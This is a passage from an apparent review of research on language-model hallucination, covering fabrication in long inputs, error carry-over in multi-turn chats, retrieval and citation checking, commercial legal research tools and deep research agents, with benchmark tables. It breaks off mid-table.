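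*CLADE* (2026) compared pages with no information about the answer with pages that gave only its general category. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 84% of questions when the page had no information and 55% when it named the category. Two other small models showed similar drops. Across the three, the extra answers were split fairly evenly between right and wrong, so some of the guesses made sensible use of the hint. Neither study shows how strong the effect is at 200,000 tokens, but both found more unsupported answers when they changed what the text was about, an effect that Roig's comparison of lengths cannot test.

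### Adding nothing but padding

Roig's longer inputs also contain more near-matches, which might explain the rise in fabrication. In the original RIKER study, the collection grew from 110 documents at 32,000 tokens to 637 at 200,000, and all of them were leases, sales reports or staff evaluations. Some questions also get harder in larger collections, since counting a landlord's leases among 60 takes more work than among 10. This added difficulty can't explain the rise in fabrication, because a question about a nonexistent tenant has the same answer in any collection.

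In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of input length by keeping the question and evidence fixed and adding only padding. They put the evidence at the start, unrelated essays in the middle and the question at the end. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word when asked, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%.

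To rule out distraction by the essays, Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. They then masked the padding, so that the model could not attend to it but the evidence stayed just as far from the question. Llama still lost 21 points on the exam problems with 30,000 masked tokens. Moving the evidence next to the question didn't prevent a loss either.

Commercial models of the time mostly lost less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 1 point on the exam problems and Gemini 2.0 lost 4. Claude lost 68 points and ended at about 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. A score that low suggests Claude often gave no usable answer, so the drop is poor evidence that its reasoning got worse.

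In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes the conclusion that length alone lowers accuracy. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of padding and asked for the code. When the padding was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5 1.5B gave the correct code at least 96% of the time at every length from 8,000 tokens up. When Liu masked the same padding at 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell to about 50%.

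Masking therefore harms performance in a way that ordinary text in the same place does not. Liu attributes this to the long gap it leaves between the evidence and the question, which never occurs in training. Blank space is also an unusual input. On exam problems at about 4,000 tokens, the same model scored 59% without padding, 58% with neutral text and 36% with blank space. Du and colleagues designed the masking and blank-space conditions to isolate the effect of length, but the results probably partly reflect how models respond to unusual inputs.

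This objection doesn't undermine Du and colleagues' result with ordinary essays. The remaining disagreement may come from the tasks, because Liu's model only had to look up a number, while theirs had to solve a problem. Liu also accepts that length may hurt reasoning even if it barely affects lookup.

Liu's evidence for competition also has a weakness. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the padding consisted of other sentences about secret codes, but some of those sentences gave a different code for the same river, and nothing in the text showed which code was right. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 such contradictions on average, so even a perfect reader could only guess. In tests of up to 2,048 tokens, where some inputs had no contradictions, sentences about other codes had almost no effect on accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that contradictory sources make a model less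 accurate. Gao and colleagues' passages, which a filter had checked for the answer, are the better test of near-matches.

Liu also measured $a^*$ directly in more than 126,000 trials. Depending on the model, $a^*$ explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, while length explained at most 8%. This fits the attention account, but Liu did not intervene on attention, so this evidence is only correlational.

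None of the padding experiments tested a model on information that was missing from the text. Du and colleagues give an example of the opposite error, in which a model given a simple sum and 25,000 blank spaces copied out every value it needed and then replied that it could not determine the answer. On present evidence, length can make a model worse at using what it has read, but nobody has shown that neutral padding makes it fabricate more.

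### Position and training length

The position of information in the text was once the best-known explanation for failures on long inputs. The 2023 paper *Lost in the Middle* found that models of the time used information at the start and end of a text much better than information in the middle. This effect doesn't show up clearly in newer models. In HALC-Bench, the ten models that read their full input answered correctly an average of 84% of the time when the transcript was near the beginning, 81% when it was in the middle and 80% when it was near the end. Individual models varied more, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best in the middle, but with only 68 questions at each position, much of that variation could be chance.

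Position is also a poor explanation for many of the fabrications in RIKER. If a tenant appears in none of the documents, there is no passage about them for the model to overlook. Position could matter when a lease has no pet deposit clause, because the model has to find that lease before it can determine that the clause is missing.

Models may also fabricate more in long contexts because they see too few very long texts in training. Du and colleagues favour this explanation for their padding results, and the damage from masking fits it, but neither they nor Liu varied how much long text a model was trained on. The strongest hint is that GLM 4.6's fabrication rate rose fivefold between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, while the number of documents in the original RIKER collections rose by only about 70%. Each additional near-match should do less harm than the last, so near-matches are unlikely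 to cause such a jump. A model given texts longer than it learned to handle well might fail this abruptly, but a fault in the serving software, like the one Roig suspects for DeepSeek V3.1, could produce the same jump.

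## How errors carry over in long conversations

A chatbot's earlier replies are part of the context for each new one. Suppose its first reply cites the invented article by Orvanger and Tsele, and the user then asks what later research has found. The context now contains two authors' names, a title and the claim that dispensing errors double after three consecutive night shifts. Nothing marks that passage as a guess, so the model can use it as it would a pasted document. It may cite the article again, invent a follow-up study by the same pair, or recommend a limit on night shifts based on that claim.

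If $q$ stands for the user's messages and $r$ for the model's replies, the probability of the reply at turn $T$ is

$$P(r_T \mid q_1, r_1, q_2, r_2, \dots, r_{T-1}, q_T)$$

A mistake in the model's first reply, $r_1$, is part of the input for every later reply. It can also change the user's later questions, because the user responds to what the model wrote.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect self-conditioning and demonstrates it with a task that requires no outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

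Each answer is scored only on the latest step. If the total should be 40 but the model's total is 43, and the next word is worth −12, an answer of 31 counts as right. An earlier mistake therefore doesn't automatically make later answers count as wrong.

Longer conversations often contain more errors, so Sinha and colleagues had to separate the effect of length from the effect of errors. They wrote the conversation history themselves, made a chosen share of the earlier answers wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the first turn, which is an effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which length can't explain because it stayed the same.

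Larger models were no less susceptible. Models that write out their reasoning before answering were unaffected by earlier errors.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from training models to predict likely text. A page of sums with many mistakes probably continues with more mistakes, so a model that imitates text well will add some. The same reasoning would apply to a page of dubious references, but the experiment can't show how large the effect would be there.

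*Pigeonholing* (2026) provides some evidence from harder problems. Models attempted each problem 50 times, with and without wrong answers in their own earlier turns. For Gemma 2 9B on graduate-level science questions, the correlation between accuracy with and without these errors was 0.30 after two wrong answers, 0.07 after five and about zero after ten. The model's accuracy on a problem in a clean conversation was therefore almost no use for predicting its accuracy after many errors.

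The three commercial models in the study varied widely. On spatial puzzles, the correlation after two wrong answers was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1. These correlations measure whether the same problems stay easy, not how far accuracy falls.

### Three turns with required citations

*HalluHard*, a benchmark that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, tests models in conversations where they must cite their sources. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One legal question asks whether a court can admit testimony that a mechanic on trial for assault had talked the night before about visiting his mother in a distant city. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000.

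After the model answers, a second language model plays the user. It reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question, and it does this twice, so the first model gives three replies in total. Each question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations.

For law, research and medicine, software samples up to five claims from each reply. A judge built on GPT-5-mini searches for evidence on each claim in up to five rounds, downloads web pages and PDFs, and keeps the most relevant 1,500 words or so. It then decides whether the reference matches a real source and whether that source supports the claim. The claim counts as hallucinated if either answer is no, and the hallucination rate is

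$$H = \frac{\text{hallucinated claims}}{\text{extracted and verifiable claims}}$$

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues judged conversations from only 100 opening questions in each of these fields, or at most 1,500 claims per model and field. Coding replies rarely cite anything, so the judge marks a whole coding reply as hallucinated if it finds at least one nonexistent package, faulty installation command or invented function. The overall rate of about 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with search is therefore an average of three per-claim rates and one per-reply rate for coding.

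The judge is fairly accurate, but the evidence for this comes from a small sample. The 120 or so claims that two postgraduates checked by hand came from only ten research replies. Agreement was as follows:

| Comparison | Reference is real | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| *HalluHard* judge with the annotators | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the annotators | 98.0% | 84.9% |

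The judge's lead over the OpenAI model on support is only about four claims. Another annotator reviewed 100 of the judge's legal verdicts and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on support. The annotator was checking verdicts already given, which tends to raise agreement.

The judge is also strict. It counts a partly supported claim as unsupported, and it rejected a reference to a real physics-education article, which a human annotator had accepted, because the citation gave the last page as 644 instead of 645. Some of the "hallucinated" claims are therefore slight overstatements or citations with trivial errors, so Opus 4.5's 84% hallucination rate on research questions without search does not mean that it invented 84% of its sources.

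### Why later replies are worse

Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine, but fell in coding. Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to the way coding conversations start with a broad request to build something and narrow to fixing a particular function, which gives the model fewer chances to make things up.

That explanation also makes the result for the other three fields harder to interpret. If coding questions get easier as the conversation continues, legal and medical questions may get harder, which would raise the rate without any self-conditioning. The simulated user may also ask about an invented source by name, which turns the model's mistake into a false premise in the next question.

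More direct evidence comes from the research questions, where Fan and colleagues counted how many wrong references from the first reply appeared again later:

| Model | Wrong references in the first reply | Repeated later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 (5.4%) |
| GPT-5 thinking | 223 | 21 (9.4%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 (20.5%) |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 152 | 19 (12.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 (3.9%) |
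| DeepSeek Chat | 331 | 21 (6.3%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 433 | 16 (3.7%) |

Across the seven models, 137 of 1,860 wrong references (about 7%) reappeared, so copying does occur but probably explains only part of the rise. An early error can also do damage without being copied, for instance if the model drops the reference but keeps the false conclusion.

The count lacks a comparison with correct references. If models repeated those equally often, the table would show only that they tend to reuse sources.

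Reasoning removed self-conditioning in the running sums but had no consistent effect on references. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek repeated a smaller share of their wrong references when they reasoned first, but GPT-5 repeated a larger share. A plausible reason for the difference between the tasks is that a model can recalculate a sum from the numbers in its prompt but can't check whether an article exists without search.

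A cleaner test would copy the design of the running-sum experiment. Researchers could make a second version of a conversation, replacing the wrong references in the first reply with real ones, then ask the same follow-up question in both versions and compare the references in the answers. Any difference would come from the errors, since the question and the length of the conversation would be the same.

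### What search changes

Search should reduce carry-over because fewer invented references would enter the conversation. For research questions, Fan and colleagues report reference failures and unsupported claims separately. The last column below shows the rate of unsupported claims minus the rate of reference failures.

| Model | Reference failed | Claim unsupported | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
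| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 45.7 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 45.2 |

When a reference fails, the judge automatically counts its claim as unsupported too, so the two rates overlap. Subtracting the rate of failed references from the rate of unsupported claims leaves roughly the rate of claims that are unsupported even though their reference passed.

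Both models made far fewer reference errors with search, but unsupported citations made up about 45% of GPT-5.2's claims with or without it. Search still helped GPT-5.2 somewhat, because many more of its references were sound. Among claims with a sound reference, the unsupported share fell from 64% to 48%. For Opus 4.5, that share fell from 74% to 24%.

Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model can then copy a correct title and author list from the results page and fill in the findings from memory. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing pages it could read, and those pages are less useful to someone who needs the original research.

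The gains also varied by field. Search lowered Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on medical guidelines from 85.6% to 29.2%, but its coding rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. With search, GPT-5.2's coding rate fell from 32.2% to 15.8%, but its legal rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

### Obscure works and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also ran a side experiment with 350 short questions to see when models guess and when they decline. The questions on art and research used fixed templates, such as asking for a paper's DOI or an artwork's creator. Some were about real but obscure items, including papers with fewer than 50 citations and works by lesser-known artists in local galleries. Others were about nonexistent ones, such as a painting called "Fragments of the Lost Meridian".

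The models gave more false answers about the obscure items and declined more often on the invented ones. Fan and colleagues attribute this to partial memory, since obscure titles appear rarely in the training data and invented ones do not appear at all. GPT-5.2 declined much more often when it reasoned first, especially on obscure items, but the DeepSeek models showed the opposite pattern.

These results seem to conflict with those of Dasu and colleagues, whose models accepted 94% of nonexistent JavaScript packages. Both the models and the requests were different. A question about who wrote a paper draws attention to the paper, whereas in a request for code, the package is a detail of a larger job.

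Although the experiment used single questions, it suggests why an invented reference may be hard to remove from a conversation. If a user asked about Orvanger and Tsele's article in a new chat, many models would decline to answer because the title never appeared in their training data. Later in the original chat, the model can answer the same question by copying the authors, year and journal from its first reply.

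If this reasoning is right, a user who doubts a reference should ask about it in a new conversation. Fan and colleagues did not test this, and the model's answer would be only a hint, since models also decline to answer about real works. Searching a catalogue is more reliable.

### Confidence after neutral follow-ups

A repeated error would do more harm if the model also became more confident in it. Kumaran and colleagues found that showing the small model Gemma 3 12B its own answer raised its confidence by about 21 points. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in three much stronger models, using follow-ups that neither agreed nor disagreed with the answer.

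Each conversation began with a question, followed by four requests, such as to elaborate or explain the reasoning step by step. Drift is the model's stated confidence at the fifth turn minus its stated confidence at the first. In the table, $d$ is the average drift divided by its standard deviation.

| Model | Average drift | $d$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3.2 points | −0.63 | 0.03 |
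| GPT-5.2 | +0.7 points | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.1 points | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Harshavardhan had predicted that confidence would rise, but the only statistically significant change was a drop in Claude's confidence. This is weak evidence, because each model answered only 15 questions in this condition, and with three models there is about an 8% chance that at least one would produce such a low $p$-value by luck. One of the follow-ups also asked what the model was most and least confident about, which could make a model more cautious.

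Nearly all of the drop in Claude's confidence came from five open-ended questions, on which it fell from about 87% to 78%. On factual questions, confidence didn't drift in any of the three models. It was already close to 100%, with almost no room to rise. So a false factual answer would probably sound as certain at the fifth turn as at the first.

Harshavardhan also concludes that conversation disrupts a natural improvement in calibration. As a control, the models answered the same question five times in separate chats. Gemini's calibration error fell from 0.327 in the first chat to 0.005 in the second, but Gemini could not have learned from the first because separate chats share no memory.

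The scoring is a more likely cause. Suppose a model states nearly 100% confidence on all 15 questions, and the grader marks the ten factual and technical answers right and the five open-ended ones wrong. The calibration error is then about 5/15, or 0.33. If the grader marks the open-ended answers right next time, the error falls to almost zero. Open-ended questions have no single correct answer, so a calibration error that depends on them means little.

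### Dozens of turns and hundreds of steps

Three turns is a short conversation, and five is not much longer. For longer runs, the best evidence comes from tasks much simpler than writing with references. If a model completes each step correctly with a constant probability $p$, its chance of completing $t$ steps without error is $p^t$. Sinha and colleagues use this to calculate the length $H_s$ at which the chance of a perfect run falls to $s$:

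$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of making no errors falls to one half after about 69 steps. At 99.9%, this takes about 693 steps. A small improvement in a model that is already accurate can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

Real models did worse than in this calculation. Qwen3 32B was almost perfect on the first step of the running sum, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. A constant accuracy per turn would have to be below about 95.5% to produce that result. Self-conditioning on mistakes affects how many errors follow the first one. It can't explain this drop, because a run fails at its first mistake, before the history contains any error to imitate.

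Models that reason before answering completed far more steps. In a single turn, GPT-5 could complete more than 2,100 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 could complete 432. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The difficulty of each step matters too. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models of the same Qwen3 family kept a written counter that rose by one at each turn. The counter stayed accurate where the running sum had failed, probably because adding one is easier than looking up a number and adding two digits. The paper contrasts this with a study by Pai and Xian of 196 tool calls, each depending on earlier ones, in which a model lost track of the round number, which it never wrote down.

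Writing down the current state may therefore help an agent (a model that carries out a long task with tools) keep its place. However, none of these runs involved references, and a written record preserves errors as well as facts. If an agent saves Orvanger and Tsele's article in its notes at step 5, the article will still be there when the agent writes its report at step 150.

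## Retrieval before writing and reference checks after it

Software can look up references before a model writes, so that the model works from retrieved documents, or afterwards, to check the citations it produced. Searching first removes most fabricated citations, but far fewer citations to real sources that don't support the claim. Checking afterwards also catches most fabricated citations, but a larger share of its warnings are false when fabrications are rare.

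### Six steps from question to citation

Companies often sell systems that combine search and writing as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Such a system decides whether to search, forms a query, ranks the results, reads the best ones, writes an answer and attaches sources. It can fail at any step. Many of the examples below come from *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), who tested commercial legal research tools and could compare each answer with the list of documents the tool had fetched.

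Models with web search sometimes don't use it. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test of bibliographic records, GPT-5 answered 49 of 931 requests without searching, 48 of them about famous papers. It got 85.1% of the fields right in those 49 entries, compared with 91.7% for all the famous papers, so answering from memory was probably a little less accurate than searching would have been.

Writing the search query can take the same expertise as answering the question. One bar exam question was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The underlying issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool, retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

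Search software usually ranks documents by how similar their text is to the query, and similar text can be about something else. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it returned a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, which another judge had decided. Similarity also doesn't show whether a later court overruled a decision.

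A model can retrieve the right document and still misread it. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, another Thomson Reuters tool, reported that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in things they made in the game Second Life. But the passage it cited describes an announcement by the defendant, the game's developer. A model can also add details from memory while writing, such as a precise statistic that the source doesn't contain.

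Some tools may add citations only after the text is finished. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations in a second pass and leaves out any case it has marked as overruled. If so, readers can't see the sources of the claims that most need checking.

They also estimated how often each kind of failure contributed to a hallucinated answer. An answer can have more than one cause:

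| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Accepting a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would help Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw's tool often had relevant documents and drew the wrong conclusion from them.

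### Why unsupported citations remain

Retrieval prevents most fabricated citations because copying a title and a list of authors is much easier than recalling them. The model can also write only the number of a document in the search results and leave a program to fill in the reference from the database record. Based on earlier studies and a test of 100 references, Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, reports that academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit almost never invent a reference, because code supplies them. The remaining problems are small errors copied from the database and real papers cited for claims they don't support.

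No similar rule can guarantee that a cited document supports the claim, because a person or a program still has to read the document. Fan and colleagues' comparison of models with and without search, described in the previous section, is consistent with this account.

A model that writes its own links can still fabricate them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that leading commercial models and research agents fabricated 3% to 13% of their web addresses.

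### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers use two measures to score how well citations support a text. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a citation whose cited sources support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant to the sentence they accompany. Suppose a model writes four sentences, all of which need a citation:

| Sentence | Sources cited | Support |
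|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists feel more tired on night shifts. | A | A supports it |
| Tiredness slows reactions and weakens memory. | B, C | Each supports half |
| Dispensing errors double after three night shifts. | D | None, since D is about hospital parking |
| Most hospitals limit consecutive night shifts. | None | None |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the four citations are relevant, so citation precision is 75%. If the model deleted the citation to D, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%.

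Precision is often the more lenient measure. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instructs its judge model to count a citation as relevant if the source supports some key points of the sentence. A study that asked pharmacists how tired they felt after three night shifts but did not count errors might pass as a source for the third sentence. Neither measure shows whether a sentence is true, since sources can be wrong and some uncited sentences are correct.

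### Legal tools sold as free of hallucinations

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Magesh and colleagues tested both companies' tools in spring 2024 with 202 questions, which they registered publicly in advance so that they couldn't pick questions to suit the results. Eighty were general research questions, 70 were about particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 22 had false premises and 30 were about simple facts.

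Graders with legal expertise read every answer and counted it as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused or gave correct information without a citation. Another grader, using only the written criteria, agreed with the original label on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
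|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without any documents. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate mainly because it left most questions without a complete answer. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated.

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, which gave Westlaw more room for mistakes. If every word carried the same risk, the extra length alone would raise a 17% error rate to about 26%, so length may explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools' error rates.

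The vendors objected to the study. Its first version covered only one Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI, because the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company replied that the researchers had used the wrong product for this kind of research, and then gave them access to the Westlaw tool. That tool gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, and about twice as many hallucinated ones.

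Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. It had used hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a senior lawyer settling disagreements. Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, suggested that the study included types of question that customers rarely ask. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions were deliberately hard, and they don't estimate the error rate in everyday use. But unusual questions can't explain the whole difference, because hallucination rates were also high on general legal research, and the tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, which are probably the least typical.

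LexisNexis said that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate and that it had released an improved system in late April 2024, just after the tests of its tool ended. It also explained that "linked" means the user can open the cited case. By that definition, LexisNexis was promising only that the case exists. Magesh and colleagues also counted false statements and unsupported citations as hallucinations, so the promise could be true of a tool that hallucinated in 17% of its answers. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) argues that a real case that doesn't support the claim may be worse than an invented one.

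These results are more than two years old, and a later test didn't include the same products. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT, three smaller legal tools and a group of lawyers. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four AI products scored within four points of each other. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing.

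### Deep research agents

A deep research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) evaluated 14 models in this role on 130 questions from two existing benchmarks. Software extracted each citation with the claim it accompanied and tried to open the link. A judge model then assessed whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the specific facts. The first column of figures gives the share of questions for which the model produced a report with valid citations.

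| Model | Cited report | Link works | On topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 100% | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 52% |
| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
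| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

A working link to a page on the right topic is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. GPT-5.4 had the most reliable links of the commercial models and nearly always cited pages on the right topic, but fewer than half of its citations supported the facts in the claim.

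Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. The table gives the share of citations that supported the facts:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

They attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model with more pages to combine is more likely to mix up which page said what. That is plausible, and near-matches do similar damage in long inputs. But the numbers of citations appear to be small. Opus 4.6's percentages at 10, 50 and 70 calls could come from as few as 39, 49 and 47 citations. The success rates in the main table are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so each model may have answered only 30 of the 130 questions.

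Several scoring rules probably make support look worse than it is. When a passage ends with a citation, the software assigns it to every preceding uncited sentence, including sentences it may not have been meant to support. The software also tests each source separately, so a claim that needs two sources can fail with both. Uncertain judgments also count as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* describes an earlier benchmark with much higher support scores, from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The ranking of models and the contrast between working links and supported facts are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

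In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced such errors through three open-source systems to find where they begin. In each system, searcher agents summarise web pages, researcher agents write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator agent assembles the final report. On 20 questions, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on one small model.

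Agents that summarised one page at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of their sentences. When AI-Q's searcher summarised all the results of a query together, the rate was 62%. Combining sources therefore seems much harder for these systems than summarising a single source.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes. In these cases, its material supported the sentence, but it left out a citation, gave an incomplete set of citations or relied on notes without any. A low recall score therefore doesn't mean that most of the failing sentences are false. In TrajectoryKit, by contrast, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often a made-up statistic attached to a real source.

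Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple repairs on AI-Q. In one, they told the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and in the other, they gave it extracts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes. On a larger set of 50 questions, each repair raised citation recall by about 5 points from 64.5%. The standard errors were around 4 points, so part of the gain could be due to chance. The judge model used for all these figures matched human labels on only 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

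### Whether tests without search still matter

Rao and Callison-Burch argue that testing chatbots' references without search no longer reflects how researchers work, since the main chatbots now offer search. A test of how many bad references a chatbot will produce should have search switched on.

The argument for closed-book tests is that a model can't look up every sentence. GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources for each bibliographic record, and at that rate, checking every sentence of a 40-sentence answer would take 2,000 sources. The model has to choose what to look up, and it can choose well only if it can identify gaps in its knowledge. A closed-book test that allows abstention measures something close to that ability.

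The search tool also affects how much memory matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 38.7 points less accurate on recent papers than on famous ones, while Gemini 3 Flash was only 9.7 points less accurate, although both searched for nearly every entry. A closed-book score is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate of a system with good search. It is more useful for predicting what the system will do when it skips the search or finds nothing.

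### Repairing a reference after the model writes it

Rao and Callison-Burch asked for each record in BibTeX, a text format that stores a reference as separate fields. The next table gives accuracy by field, averaged over GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash:

| Field | All papers | Famous papers | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of publication | 91% | 99% | 72% |
| First author | 91% | 97% | 80% |
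| Year | 88% | 99% | 67% |
| Journal or conference | 88% | 97% | 67% |
| Volume | 83% | 90% | 57% |
| Title | 81% | 91% | 72% |
| Pages | 78% | 93% | 41% |
| DOI | 76% | 90% | 52% |
| Issue number | 72% | 74% | 59% |

The author figures are generous because they count only the first author's surname. Requiring every surname lowers the overall figure to about 80%. Most errors were omissions, with 10.1% of fields missing and 1.8% fabricated. Entries rarely described a different paper. Of the 1,372 faulty entries, only 14 took three or more fields from another work, and 895 had one or two errors.

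To repair the entries, Rao and Callison-Burch built clibib, a small program that takes an identifier such as a DOI and fetches the published record through the server behind Zotero, a reference manager. No model writes any part of that record. They used clibib in two ways. In one-stage use, the model searches the web, calls clibib and writes the entry in a single process. In two-stage use, the model first writes its entry as usual. Software then fetches the record, and the model's only remaining task is to correct its entry against it.

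| Fields correct | Search only | One-stage | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | not possible | 94.9% |

Two-stage use, which separates search from revision, raised the share of entirely correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. It introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% for one-stage use. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the difference to this separation, because it gives the model only one simple task at a time.

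The comparison seems to favor two-stage use, though. In two-stage use, the software appears to have looked up each paper by the web address or DOI in the benchmark's data, whereas in one-stage use the model had to find the identifier itself. Some of the advantage may therefore come from starting with the right paper. Rao and Callison-Burch also used clibib to build much of the answer key, so its records would tend to match the key. Someone who starts with only a title would probably gain no more than this.

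Even a perfect lookup tool can find only the papers in its databases. In one-stage use, clibib found no record in 11.1% of lookups and 18.2% of those for AI papers, many of which are workshop papers or preprints without a DOI.

### Checking citations for courts

Checking a court filing takes more than looking up each case, because a real case can still be cited with the wrong page number or a false description. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, describes a Princeton test of whether models can do this checking. The benchmark has 1,300 excerpts, 1,000 of them from real appellate briefs with planted errors. The federal briefs date from 2012 to 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. According to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), the paper behind the article, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations are bad, a much higher share than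 in real filings.

GPT-5, working as an agent that could search legal databases and the web, caught 82.8% of the bad citations, nearly 20 points more than without those tools. The results varied by type of error:

| Error | Caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
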